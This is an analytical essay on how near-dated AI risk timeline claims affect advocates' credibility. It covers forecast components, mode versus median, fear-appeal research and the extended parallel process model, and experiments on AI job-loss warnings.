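# How Alarming Timeline Claims Affect the Credibility of AI Risk Advocacy

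## What a timeline claim says and what credibility means

AI risk advocacy is the effort to persuade the public or governments to act against severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many advocates attach a date to the danger, such as "by 2027" or "by the end of the decade". A timeline claim is a statement of when an AI capability or an AI-caused harm will arrive, with or without a probability. A near date gives listeners a reason to act now. Once the date arrives, anyone can also check whether the predicted event has happened.

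Campaigners, professional forecasters, company heads, and current and former employees of AI companies all issue such warnings and forecasts. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) cites a statement, signed by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies, that calls for an international effort to build the tools for managing the speed of AI development. The former employees include Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*). All these groups address the general public, legislators and the staff who brief them, and experts in AI and in fields that AI may change.

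### How "short" came to mean a few years

Until recently, the predicted dates were too far off for most listeners to expect to check them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in the subtitle of an essay about this change that the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s "should be jarring". Toner (2025) recalled that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start on safety research and international agreements at once, because these could take that long to prepare. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that such AI would come in the next 30 years, and preferred to work on bias, surveillance and labour conditions. Even the modest version of the short view needed defending, and one 2016 post took 8,500 words to argue for a better than 10% chance by 2036.

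Both camps now expect human-level AI sooner than they did. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, which brings the account up to 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that "short" now means within about five years, and that many defenders of long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to count as short. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that matches people across most mental work) fell from about 50 years away to about five within five years. In July 2026 Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, said opinions in the industry ranged from superintelligence in 2028 to superintelligence 25 years away.

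Many informed people have moved much less. A commenter on a repost of Toner's essay described someone asking a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them. They laughed and said "not in our lifetimes". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that company leaders warn about. But the forecasters who expected slower progress have not been more accurate recently. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI progress. It found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had expected it only a little too soon. Todd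 did not score predictions of catastrophe.

A speaker who names a date 20 years off will probably never have to answer for it. A date one to three years off arrives while the same legislators are in office and the same journalists still have their notes. As timelines shortened, speakers therefore had more reason to speak up but also stood to lose more credibility if they were wrong.

### The five components of a claim

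A complete timeline claim includes an event, a date, a probability, a harm and a requested action. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a claim with all five in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026. The event is the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The date is 2027 and the probability is "likely". They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will reach a further milestone, the ability to automate all white-collar work, before 2028. On harm, they argue that companies are not on track to align a SAR, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals the companies intend, and that using a misaligned SAR to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They ask for a pause or a marked slowing of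 frontier development, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. In its previous update, in August 2026, the group admitted that it had not been clear about this. Its supplementary materials implied that the dates took possible slowdowns into account, while some of the authors were assuming that they did not. The difference matters for advocacy because, if governments heed the warning and halt development in 2027, an unconditional forecast will look like a failed prediction, whereas a conditional one will remain untested.

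Most claims that reach the public lack at least one component, and each omission causes a different problem. If a claim doesn't define the event it predicts, nobody can tell afterwards whether it came true. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027", which it does not define. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), points out that Benaich is otherwise unusually careful about scoring his own predictions. He counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" states none.

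The date of a forecast also depends on how AGI is defined. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert put AGI at 2050. According to Lee, the panel's definition requires AGI to outperform a top-10% expert on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Some of the 23-year gap between that forecast and Benaich's must reflect real disagreement and some must reflect different definitions, but nobody can work out how much is due to each unless Benaich defines AGI.

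Ord thinks the vague terms are useful while what they describe is still far off. He compares them to the cloud around a mountain's peak. Hikers at the foot can sensibly plan for the cloud and bring ropes, but once the mist begins to thicken around them, they may not agree on whether they are in it. He thinks AGI has reached that stage. For example, a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems already qualify.

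Defining an event more precisely can make it less relevant to AI risk. The expert panel also asks questions such as when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips, an example that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts with vague claims about AGI. Anyone can score a forecast on that question, but it has little to do with what worries AI risk advocates. Eli Lifland described the trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview: a vague statement is more likely to be true, but a detailed hypothesis can be worth setting out even when it is improbable.

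Some campaigners deliberately give no date. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* from If Anyone Builds It says that nobody knows. It says that a breakthrough might come tomorrow or the work might take ten more years, and that humanity should react soon. Strictly, this is a warning rather than a timeline claim, so the passage of time can't refute it. But "soon" describes when to respond, not when the danger will arrive, which gives legislators with a full agenda little help in ranking the danger against next year's budget.

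The probability is the easiest component to lose because it often depends on one word. In January 2025 Amodei said "most likely" about 2026–2027. A month later his wording was "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Forethought quotes both passages. A headline reading "AI chief says 2027" would fit either statement. In January he also named a capability but no harm, so an investor could read his sentence as good news.

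A timeline claim can specify an event, a deadline and a harm without requesting any action. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the probability that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median expert answered 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. These figures are alarming, but a reader who accepts them still has nothing in particular to support or oppose.

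### The most likely year and the median year

Even an honest and complete forecast can produce two different headlines. Suppose a forecaster divides the probability of reaching some AI milestone across years as follows, with no single year after 2030 above 10%.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year | Chance for that year if 2027 passes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
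| 2027 | 20% | 20% | – |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% | 18.75% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% | 15% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% | 12.5% |
| Later | 43% | 100% | 53.75% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2027. The median is the year by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. The cumulative probability is 47% at the end of 2029 and passes 50% during 2030, so the median is 2030. "Expert's most likely year is 2027" and "Expert expects even odds by 2030" are both accurate, but the same forecaster also thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone won't arrive in 2027.

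The last column shows the forecast if 2027 passes without the milestone. The forecaster divides each remaining chance by 0.8, the original probability that the milestone would not arrive in 2027. The years 2028 to 2030 now add up to 46.25%, less than half, so the median moves past 2030 and the mode moves to 2028. The change looks like a retreat to a newspaper reader, but it follows entirely from the original probabilities and the fact that the milestone did not arrive in 2027.

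Real forecasts have this lopsided shape. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. In early 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. His median was 2030, and the range that held 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood all this would sum it up as "you have no idea when it will happen", and that this would be a fairer summary than "four years". He also thinks most people hear a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that nothing has happened. He offers no survey to back this, but the press has had trouble distinguishing a most likely year from a median. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have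 changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared its old mode with a new median, which exaggerates the change.

### Credibility, and four things a warning can change

Credibility is a listener's judgement that a speaker is both competent and honest. A listener may see only one of these qualities in a speaker. For example, they may believe that a chief executive understands AI very well but suspect the executive of advertising, or think that a campaigner is sincere but lacks expertise.

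Credibility also differs from being right. Forecasters check their probabilities by measuring calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 20% chance, about one in five happens. The forecaster in the table could be perfectly calibrated and still, four times out of five, face an audience that remembers "2027" and saw nothing happen. One event is far too little evidence to measure calibration, but it may be all the evidence the audience has.

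When people ask whether a warning worked, they may mean that listeners believed the claim, worried about it, supported a policy, or will trust the speaker next time. These outcomes don't always occur together. An investor may believe there will be a SAR by 2027 and be delighted. A voter may worry a great deal but support no policy because he thinks no law would help. A senator may back strict rules on AI because of jobs or child safety while thinking the dates are absurd. Wiblin took advanced AI seriously enough to make programmes about it, but he declined to sign an open letter calling for a pause in 2023 and didn't support limiting dangerous research until 2026.

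An old experiment clearly separates some of these reactions. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students identical articles under different names. For example, an article on whether atomic submarines were feasible came either from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students rated trustworthy, or from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% rated trustworthy. The students learned the facts about equally well, answering 84.0% of quiz items correctly for trusted sources and 81.5% for distrusted ones. But trusted sources changed more opinions, with net movement towards the article's position in 23.0% of cases, compared with 6.6% for distrusted sources.

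The main analysis rests on only 61 students, and the effect varied considerably by topic. One of the four articles was a dated forecast, on whether television would reduce the number of cinemas by 1955. On that topic the distrusted source, a film-gossip columnist, did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine, by a net five students to four, but the difference is too small to mean anything. Students' prior opinions also affected how they judged the author. With a trusted source, 72% of the students who already agreed thought the facts justified the conclusion, compared with 50% of the others.

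Four weeks later, much of the scepticism had faded. The students tended to remember the content but stop connecting it with the source. That could help a distrusted speaker, but it may not help one who made a timeline claim, because people have a reason to look up who named the date when it arrives.

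## How fear messages work: threat, efficacy and two responses

A warning that AI could kill large numbers of people within a few years is a fear appeal, a message that describes a threat so that people will take or support protective action. Psychologists have run experiments on fear appeals since the early 1950s, mostly with warnings about smoking, disease and dangerous driving. A frightening message leads some people to follow the advice and others to avoid the subject or dismiss the speaker. In the extended parallel process model (EPPM), a theory by the communication researcher Kim Witte, the response depends on two judgements. Perceived threat is how severe listeners think a danger is and how likely they think it is to reach them. Perceived efficacy is their belief that a remedy works and that they can carry it out.

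### Where the model came from

Witte drew on three earlier theories. The oldest is the drive model of Irving Janis, who treated fear as an unpleasant state that people want to end. If following the advice relieves the fear, the relief acts as a reward and people adopt the advice. If the advice seems useless, they end the fear by ignoring or rejecting the message. Demirtaş-Madran (2021), in *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19*, explains that attitude change therefore follows an upside-down U as fear increases, because a little fear is too weak to change anyone's attitude and a great deal sets off denial.

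In an experiment that Janis and Feshbach published in 1953, a mildly frightening message worked better than a very frightening one. *Appeal to fear in health care* (Simpson, 2017) recounts their description of how people defend themselves against such messages. Some stop paying attention, some forget the message or play it down, and some turn against the communicator. Someone frightened by an AI forecast can likewise relieve the fear by deciding that the forecaster is a crank.

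Howard Leventhal's 1970 parallel process model distinguished two ways a frightened person may respond. Danger control means acting against the danger, and fear control means reducing the fear through avoidance, denial or dismissal of the speaker. Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, published in 1975 and revised in 1983, holds that for people to want to protect themselves, they must believe that the danger is severe, that it is likely to reach them, that the recommended action works (response efficacy) and that they are able to take it (self-efficacy).

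In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, Witte (1992) used the beliefs Rogers had identified to predict which of Leventhal's two processes would dominate. Witte also wanted to make fear central to the theory again, as the title suggests. In the resulting Extended Parallel Process Model (EPPM), people accept a message because of what they think about the threat and the remedy, and reject it because of fear.

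### From warning to response

According to *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995), people appraise a threat before they appraise the remedy. If the threat seems small or irrelevant, they stop there and do nothing. For example, in 1988 the US government advised 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. The test was simple and cheap, but the public barely responded because people assumed their own homes had less radon than average. The computational physicists who laughed at the idea that AI might soon replace them would have stopped at the same stage, however easy the requested action was.

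If the threat seems serious, listeners become afraid and then consider whether the remedy works and whether they can carry it out. When a message offers no remedy, they rely on past experience and existing beliefs. In the case of an AI law, they rely on their opinion of legislatures.

The listener then weighs efficacy against threat. As long as efficacy is greater, danger control dominates, and the listener looks for ways to reduce the danger and changes their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Once the threat is greater, fear control dominates, and the listener avoids the subject, denies the danger or resists the message because it feels like manipulation (reactance). According to Witte, the threat determines how strong the response is, and efficacy determines whether it is danger control or fear control.

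Witte calls the point where the threat begins to outweigh efficacy the critical point. A listener who is moderately confident in the remedy becomes more willing to act as the threat grows, but gives up once the threat begins to look insurmountable. Slightly more alarming warnings may therefore fail even when an advocate's earlier ones worked.

After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities tried to lower the perceived threat by telling people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% of people asked for information about the risk of an accident. 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and the effects of exposure. Witte concludes that the authorities had addressed the threat and neglected efficacy. Witte puts reactor accidents among the hazards that people dread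 and know little about, and expects fear control to be common with such hazards. An AI catastrophe would fit the same description, since it is unfamiliar and nobody has observed one.

### Scoring an AI warning

Witte turned the weighing of threat and efficacy into a diagnostic score:

score = perceived efficacy − perceived threat

A positive score predicts danger control and a negative score predicts fear control. In Witte's worked examples, a person rates four threat items and four efficacy items from 1 to 7, so each total ranges from 4 to 28.

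The table below applies this form to a voter who hears that AI could cause a catastrophe by 2035. In one version, the speaker gives only the warning. In the other, the speaker also names a bill that would let regulators halt the training of dangerous systems, and asks the voter to phone their representative before a committee votes on it next week. The voter, statements and ratings are all invented.

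| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) | Warning only | Warning, bill and request |
|---|---|---|
| AI could harm me or my family | 6 | 6 |
| The harm is likely to happen by the date given | 6 | 6 |
| The harm would be very serious | 7 | 7 |
| The harm would be permanent | 6 | 6 |
| Total threat | 25 | 25 |
| A law could prevent the harm | 3 | 6 |
| A law could take effect in time | 2 | 6 |
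| I know what I can do to support one | 2 | 7 |
| I am able to do it | 3 | 7 |
| Total efficacy | 10 | 26 |
| Score | −15 | +1 |

The voter finds the danger equally threatening in both versions. The EPPM predicts that the voter will avoid or dismiss the bare warning but act on the version with the bill and the request.

The model has no separate variable for time, so a date can matter only through these ratings. Suppose the speaker says 2027 instead of 2035. The voter now gives the first two statements a 7, which raises the threat to 27. But they doubt that any law could take effect so soon, so they lower that rating from 6 to 2. Efficacy falls to 22 and the score to −5. Only trials that vary how near a threat is can show whether real listeners react this way.

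The difference between the two totals doesn't show whether both are high or both are low. A listener who gives every threat statement a 7 can never score above zero, because efficacy also stops at 28. The people most convinced of the danger therefore can't count as controlling it, however good the remedy. At the other extreme, a threat of 4 and an efficacy of 5 give +1, the same score as the voter with the bill, although a threat of 4 should end the process at the first stage. Gould, Watt and colleagues (2014) note in *Using the risk behaviour diagnosis scale to understand Australian Aboriginal smoking* that Lucy Popova, who reviewed research on the EPPM in 2012, objected to the score on these grounds.

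Witte tells researchers to standardise the answers before applying the formula, although the worked examples skip this step. Standardising means subtracting the sample's average from each answer and dividing by the standard deviation. Threat, efficacy and the difference between them then all average zero across the sample, so roughly half of any sample will usually fall on each side of zero. The groups numbered 20 and 19 in one of Witte's pilot studies, and 78 and 67 in the other. Researchers can therefore use the standardised score to compare listeners with one another, but not to tell whether a whole audience has given up. If everyone at a public meeting despaired of controlling AI, to varying degrees, the score would still place about half of them in danger control.

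The pilot studies gave the score weak support. Students read a message about AIDS and condoms. In both studies, those with positive scores had significantly better attitudes to condoms but not significantly stronger intentions to use them. In the larger study, which began with 146 students, their condom use over the next six weeks didn't differ significantly either. They were also slightly more inclined to call the message exaggerated or overblown, which Witte had counted as a sign of fear control. That difference may be chance, but Witte suggested that people who already protect themselves may see less need for a warning. By the same reasoning, a listener who calls an AI forecast "hype" may be frightened, unimpressed or already doing something about the problem.

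Gould and colleagues applied the unstandardised score to 121 Aboriginal smokers in New South Wales. Most of them rated the threat very high, so 84% had negative scores, which should indicate fear control and little wish to quit. Yet 62% of those with negative scores strongly intended to quit, and negative scores were associated with greater intention to quit.

The researchers did better when they sorted the smokers by high or low threat and high or low efficacy. The 54 who were high on both tended to intend to quit, as the EPPM predicts. But the 39 with high threat and low efficacy did not show significantly more denial or avoidance. These responses appeared instead among the 19 smokers who were low on both, who should be indifferent according to the model. Gould and colleagues think the threat was still high enough to frighten this group. Denial may also have come first, since a smoker who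 has denied the danger will rate it as low. It would be just as hard to tell from a survey whether a legislator never found AI threatening or found it frightening and then dismissed it.

### Is fear without a remedy useless, weaker or harmful?

Meta-analyses of fear appeals pool the results of many experiments and report the effect as *d*, the average difference between people who received the fear appeal and a comparison group, measured in standard deviations. With a *d* of 0.3, the average person in the fear group scores higher than about 62% of the comparison group.

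*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people and found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The researchers also tested two hypotheses about messages with no efficacy statement. The strong hypothesis is that such messages backfire, moving people away from the advice, and the weak one is that they are only less effective. The data supported only the weak hypothesis, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

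The best-known earlier synthesis, Witte and Allen's (2000) *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear appeals with low-efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses. In a passage that Simpson quotes, Witte and Allen warned that fear appeals may backfire if people don't believe they can avert the threat. This is compatible with the previous finding, despite the apparent tension, because people can respond defensively to a message without moving away from its advice. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, cite a four-country study of cigarette labels in which smokers who reacted against the labels more strongly were slightly more likely to try to quit.

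An average can also obscure experiments in which a fear appeal backfired. Tannenbaum and colleagues list one by Smalec and Klingle in which the fear appeal had an effect of −0.60 with a low-efficacy message and +1.40 with a high-efficacy one, but each figure comes from only 22 people. In a tetanus vaccination experiment by Ordoñana and colleagues, which had about twice as many people in each comparison, the effect was 0.59 without an efficacy message and 0.52 with one, so the message made almost no difference.

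The case that fear without efficacy is useless rests mainly on a 2013 meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, which used very few experiments. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) summarises its results. Across eight comparisons, fear appeals had an effect of 0.11 on behaviour, which was not statistically significant. In a separate analysis of six comparisons, strong fear appeals did better by 0.31 when both kinds of efficacy were high than when either was low. An encyclopedia entry, *Appeals* (2022), states more broadly that meta-analyses have found fear appeals effective only when perceived efficacy is high. That fits the 2013 result better than it fits the larger meta-analyses.

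Bigsby and Albarracín excluded attitudes and pooled 158 comparisons of intentions and behaviour, with 19,736 people. The average effect of fear messages was 0.31. It was 0.35 when the message said that the recommended action works and 0.18 when it didn't mention this. Since 0.18 is still clearly above zero, fear messages that omit this statement appear to be weaker, but not useless. The effect was about the same whether the message said that the listener is able to take the action (0.29) or not (0.31).

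The 2015 and 2022 meta-analyses found almost the same average effect, but the second does not independently confirm the first. Dolores Albarracín co-wrote both, and the 2022 analysis started from the 2015 list of studies and added only 15 comparisons.

The finding on self-efficacy is less secure than the one on response efficacy. It conflicts with the EPPM, in which people need both beliefs, and only one of the 84 manuscripts that Bigsby and Albarracín used (Wurtele and Maddux, 1987) varied statements about the two separately. Tannenbaum and colleagues report that fear had its largest effect in that experiment, 1.42, when the message had no efficacy statement. The effect was 0.75 with a statement about response efficacy, −0.11 with one about self-efficacy, and 1.22 with both. No theory predicts that order, and it may be mostly noise because each figure is based on only 40 people.

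A 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, which covered fear appeals and other ways of raising perceived risk, found a different pattern. Interventions that raised both kinds of efficacy had an effect of 0.98, compared with 0.38 for those that raised only response efficacy. Sheeran's team grouped studies by what people came to believe, whereas Bigsby and Albarracín grouped them by what the message contained. Both results could be right if telling people "you can do this" often fails to convince them. Adding "call your senator" to an AI risk leaflet may therefore not raise readers' sense of efficacy.

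These meta-analyses pool measures of intentions, behaviour, and attitudes to the danger or the advice, but not trust in the speaker, which matters a great deal to advocates. A warning that won support for a bill but made its author look like a scaremonger would therefore count as a success. However, one experiment in Tannenbaum's list, by Fukada in 1975, did vary the source's credibility along with efficacy. Each of its figures is based on 76 Japanese women.

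| | Low-credibility source | High-credibility source |
|---|---|---|
| Low-efficacy message | −0.19 | 0.58 |
| High-efficacy message | 0.31 | 0.89 |

Only the combination of a distrusted source and a low-efficacy message did worse than the comparison message. In this experiment, a credible source helped more than a high-efficacy message, and the two together worked best. If that pattern holds for AI, giving a date without a remedy is riskiest for advocates who have already lost trust.

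### The dispute over the model

Evidence that remedies help does not by itself support the EPPM, because a simpler theory would predict the same result. Witte stated the model as a list of specific propositions, and Popova's 2012 review found no clear empirical support for them. This is partly because researchers seldom measure the steps between the message and people's response. Fear is central to the EPPM, but only 71 of Tannenbaum's 248 samples included a direct measure of it, usually just to check that the message had been frightening.

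Moussaoui and colleagues did measure the steps, in a randomised trial of a Red Cross online course about chronic disease. Their 230 participants, mostly from Mexico, saw only videos about the threat, the same videos followed by advice on how to cope, or the advice followed by the videos. Perceived efficacy, defensive reactions and intentions did not differ significantly between the three versions, though the trial was designed to detect a medium-sized effect and could have missed a small benefit. Participants with higher perceived efficacy had stronger intentions to change, but they were also more likely to deny the information, which is the opposite of what the EPPM predicts.

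In 2018 Gerjo Kok and colleagues criticised the use of fear appeals altogether, describing faith in them as a "false belief". According to Moussaoui and colleagues, Kok's team argued that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. At least seven published comments followed. Defenders rely on the positive averages in the large meta-analyses, while critics emphasise behaviour and the need for high efficacy. Many of the researchers on both sides had also worked on the rival meta-analyses. Peters and Ruiter, who wrote the 2013 analysis with Kok, also co-wrote the 2018 critique, and Albarracín co-wrote one of the replies.

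One of Simpson's two complaints about Tannenbaum's meta-analysis is that it merged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into a single effect, so it can't show that frightened people act. Bigsby and Albarracín's results partly answer this, because the effect remained when they excluded attitudes, but they still averaged intentions with behaviour. A 2024 systematic review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found 54 articles, of which only one measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to uptake.

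Simpson also complains that the experiments compared strong fear with weak fear or none, when the practical alternative is a calm message about the remedy. The evidence is better than he suggests, because Tannenbaum and colleagues list two experiments, by Duke and colleagues and by France and colleagues, that compared an efficacy message alone with the same message plus a threat. Adding the threat helped in both, by 0.67 and 0.48. The critics are right that evidence on behaviour is thin, but the stronger claim that fear almost never helps doesn't fit the experiments on attitudes and intentions.

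### When the remedy is a law

A smoker who quits benefits regardless of what other smokers do, but a voter who phones a representative about AI is protected only if enough other people also act, the legislature passes the bill, and the law works, perhaps in several countries at once. The voter therefore needs collective efficacy, the belief that a group, such as a legislature or a public, can bring about the remedy together. In the EPPM, this belief has to take the place of self-efficacy, because almost everyone already believes they can make the call.

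In the worked example, 14 of the voter's 26 efficacy points came from knowing what to do and being able to do it. If those statements had instead been about whether enough other voters would join in and whether the legislature would pass the bill, and the voter had given each a 3, efficacy would drop to 18 and the score to −7. A campaign that makes it easier to contact a politician would not change either new rating, but evidence that similar bills have passed, or that the committee is evenly split, might raise them.

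Adding up ratings is also a doubtful method when each step depends on the others, because a sum lets confidence in one step make up for despair about another. The National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020) describes an argument for multiplying the beliefs in fear-appeal theories instead. If a problem's likelihood, severity or controllability is zero, a person's motivation to act should be zero, whatever the other values are. By the same reasoning, a voter who sees a 20% chance that a bill will pass and a 50% chance that it would prevent the harm if passed should see only a 10% chance that it will pass and prevent the harm.

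Bigsby and Albarracín advise anyone who designs a fear appeal to state that the recommended action works. That is harder to do for an AI law than for a vaccine, because nobody has yet tested such a law against the danger it is meant to prevent. The warning itself can also weaken the case for the law. A speaker who says that advanced AI will outwit every human institution implies that it will outwit the regulator too. The AI Futures Project avoids part of this problem by asking governments and companies to slow development before such a system exists. But it forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which leaves them very little time.

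The audience matters more in AI risk advocacy than in health campaigns, where nearly everyone can take the recommended action. The chair of a legislative committee can schedule a hearing, and an AI researcher can refuse to work on a project, but most voters can do neither. The same timeline claim could therefore leave a voter feeling helpless and give the committee chair a reason to act, even if both are equally alarmed.

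There is little direct evidence on how fear messages work when the threat is to a whole society. About 80% of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis came from messages about health. Eleven concerned the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. The researchers did not establish why. The need for collective action can't be the whole explanation, because messages about dental hygiene also had a low average effect, at 0.10. A small 1965 experiment by Powell, listed by Tannenbaum and colleagues, varied who was in danger. A strong threat to the listener's family had an effect of 0.84, compared with 0.01 for a strong threat to the nation. Each figure comes from fewer than 30 people, so the result only hints that warnings about whole societies may have less effect.

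Politics may suit fear appeals better in other ways. Tannenbaum and colleagues found them more effective at prompting a single act, such as a vaccination, than a lasting habit, and a phone call or a vote is a single act. Attitudes also matter more in politics. A citizen who comes to favour regulation and tells a pollster so gives legislators some reason to pay attention, while a smoker gets no health benefit from disapproving of smoking if they carry on.

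The biggest mismatch concerns anger. Witte gives the example of people living next door to a nuclear reactor, who may deny the danger, ignore the reactor or join angry protests. Witte classes the protests as reactance, and therefore as fear control. That makes sense if the aim is to get residents to follow official safety advice, but much less if it is to change a law, since protest is one of the few things ordinary people can do about a danger they can't avoid individually. Witte illustrates emotional overreaction with a grassroots activist who said, "I stayed in it because I got so angry." An organisation campaigning for AI regulation would want to recruit that person. Researchers studying AI warnings therefore have to find out what angry listeners do next, because the EPPM would class both protesting and switching off the news as fear control.

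## What experiments with AI warnings have found

The EPPM doesn't settle whether a nearer date makes a warning more effective, because a nearer date can raise both the perceived threat and doubts about the remedy. In the most direct test of this with an AI warning, political scientists Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University found that the date made very little difference.

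### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 and published the results in *The Journal of Politics* as *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned respondents to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Each group's text gave a different year for the arrival of this "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060). The control group received no timeline.

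Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies, including retraining, a universal basic income, limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

Shorter timelines generally did not increase worry, or support for retraining, basic income or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a prediction, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the increase in concern as modest. Participants who had read about rapid AI progress also expected automation somewhat sooner, but the change was too small to mean much.

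When each forecast was compared with the control group, only the 2060 prediction significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that it may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. That would be a reason to avoid naming a near date, but the evidence for it is weak. A significant effect for the 2060 forecast and a non-significant one for the 2026 forecast don't show that the two effects differ significantly from each other. Menon and Zhang also didn't test how credible people found the forecasts.

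An experiment of this size could have missed a small effect but not a large one. If its four groups were equal, each had about 610 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.16 standard deviations between any two of them. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a difference of 0.29, the average effect of a fear appeal, between the 2026 and 2060 groups. It would probably have missed a difference of 0.05, though an effect that small might still matter in a campaign that reaches millions of people.

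A simple explanation is that participants reacted to the subject of job loss and paid little attention to the year. The near dates could also have told people nothing new. In Sentience Institute's nationally representative surveys, reported in *Public opinion on AI safety*, the median American in 2023 already expected human-level AI within five years. But if that were the reason, the 2060 prediction should have reassured people, and it did the opposite.

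The texts may also have barely changed readers' expectations of when they would lose their jobs. In that case, the experiment can't show what readers would want from government if they believed the "2026" prediction. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found that workers' perceived probability of losing their own job to automation affected their policy preferences and their intentions at work. Policy views can therefore change when people think they are personally at risk, but a general prediction about "transformative AI" may not convince them that they are.

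Before ChatGPT, three of Zhang's experiments had also raised awareness of workplace automation without increasing support for policies that would prepare workers for it, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019).

These results may not fully apply to AI risk advocacy, for two reasons. The threat was job loss, which people can imagine surviving and may see as their own problem to solve, for instance by retraining, whereas they could not protect themselves from extinction that way. The fieldwork also predates the AI capabilities and publicity of 2026. The Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) found that the proportion of Americans who expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. In March 2024, a warning about 2026 probably sounded stranger to an office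 worker than a warning about 2028 does now, so a repeat of the experiment might find a larger effect.

### Why a nearer danger should matter more

Menon and Zhang based their experiment on construal level theory, which holds that people think about psychologically distant events in abstract terms and close events in concrete ones. An event is psychologically distant if it seems far from one's own life in time, space, social connection or likelihood. A catastrophe in 2060 should therefore seem vague, while one in 2027 should make people think of their own children at their current school.

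Some people's stated reasons for dismissing AI risk fit the theory. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the explanations of Americans who rejected it, and 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction. Others said that AI was not a threat yet, and many of them added that other threats were more imminent. The answers of this second group suggest that they would change their minds if someone convinced them that the danger is near, but the reasons people give for an opinion are not always what would change it.

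Experiments on other risks have given the theory only mixed support. People who have lived through extreme weather report stronger belief in climate change, which suggests that closeness matters. But in *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe deliberate attempts to reduce psychological distance as having inconsistent effects on attitudes and behaviour. Menon and Zhang likewise describe their result as part of a larger literature in which making people feel closer to a risk does not necessarily increase support for policies against it.

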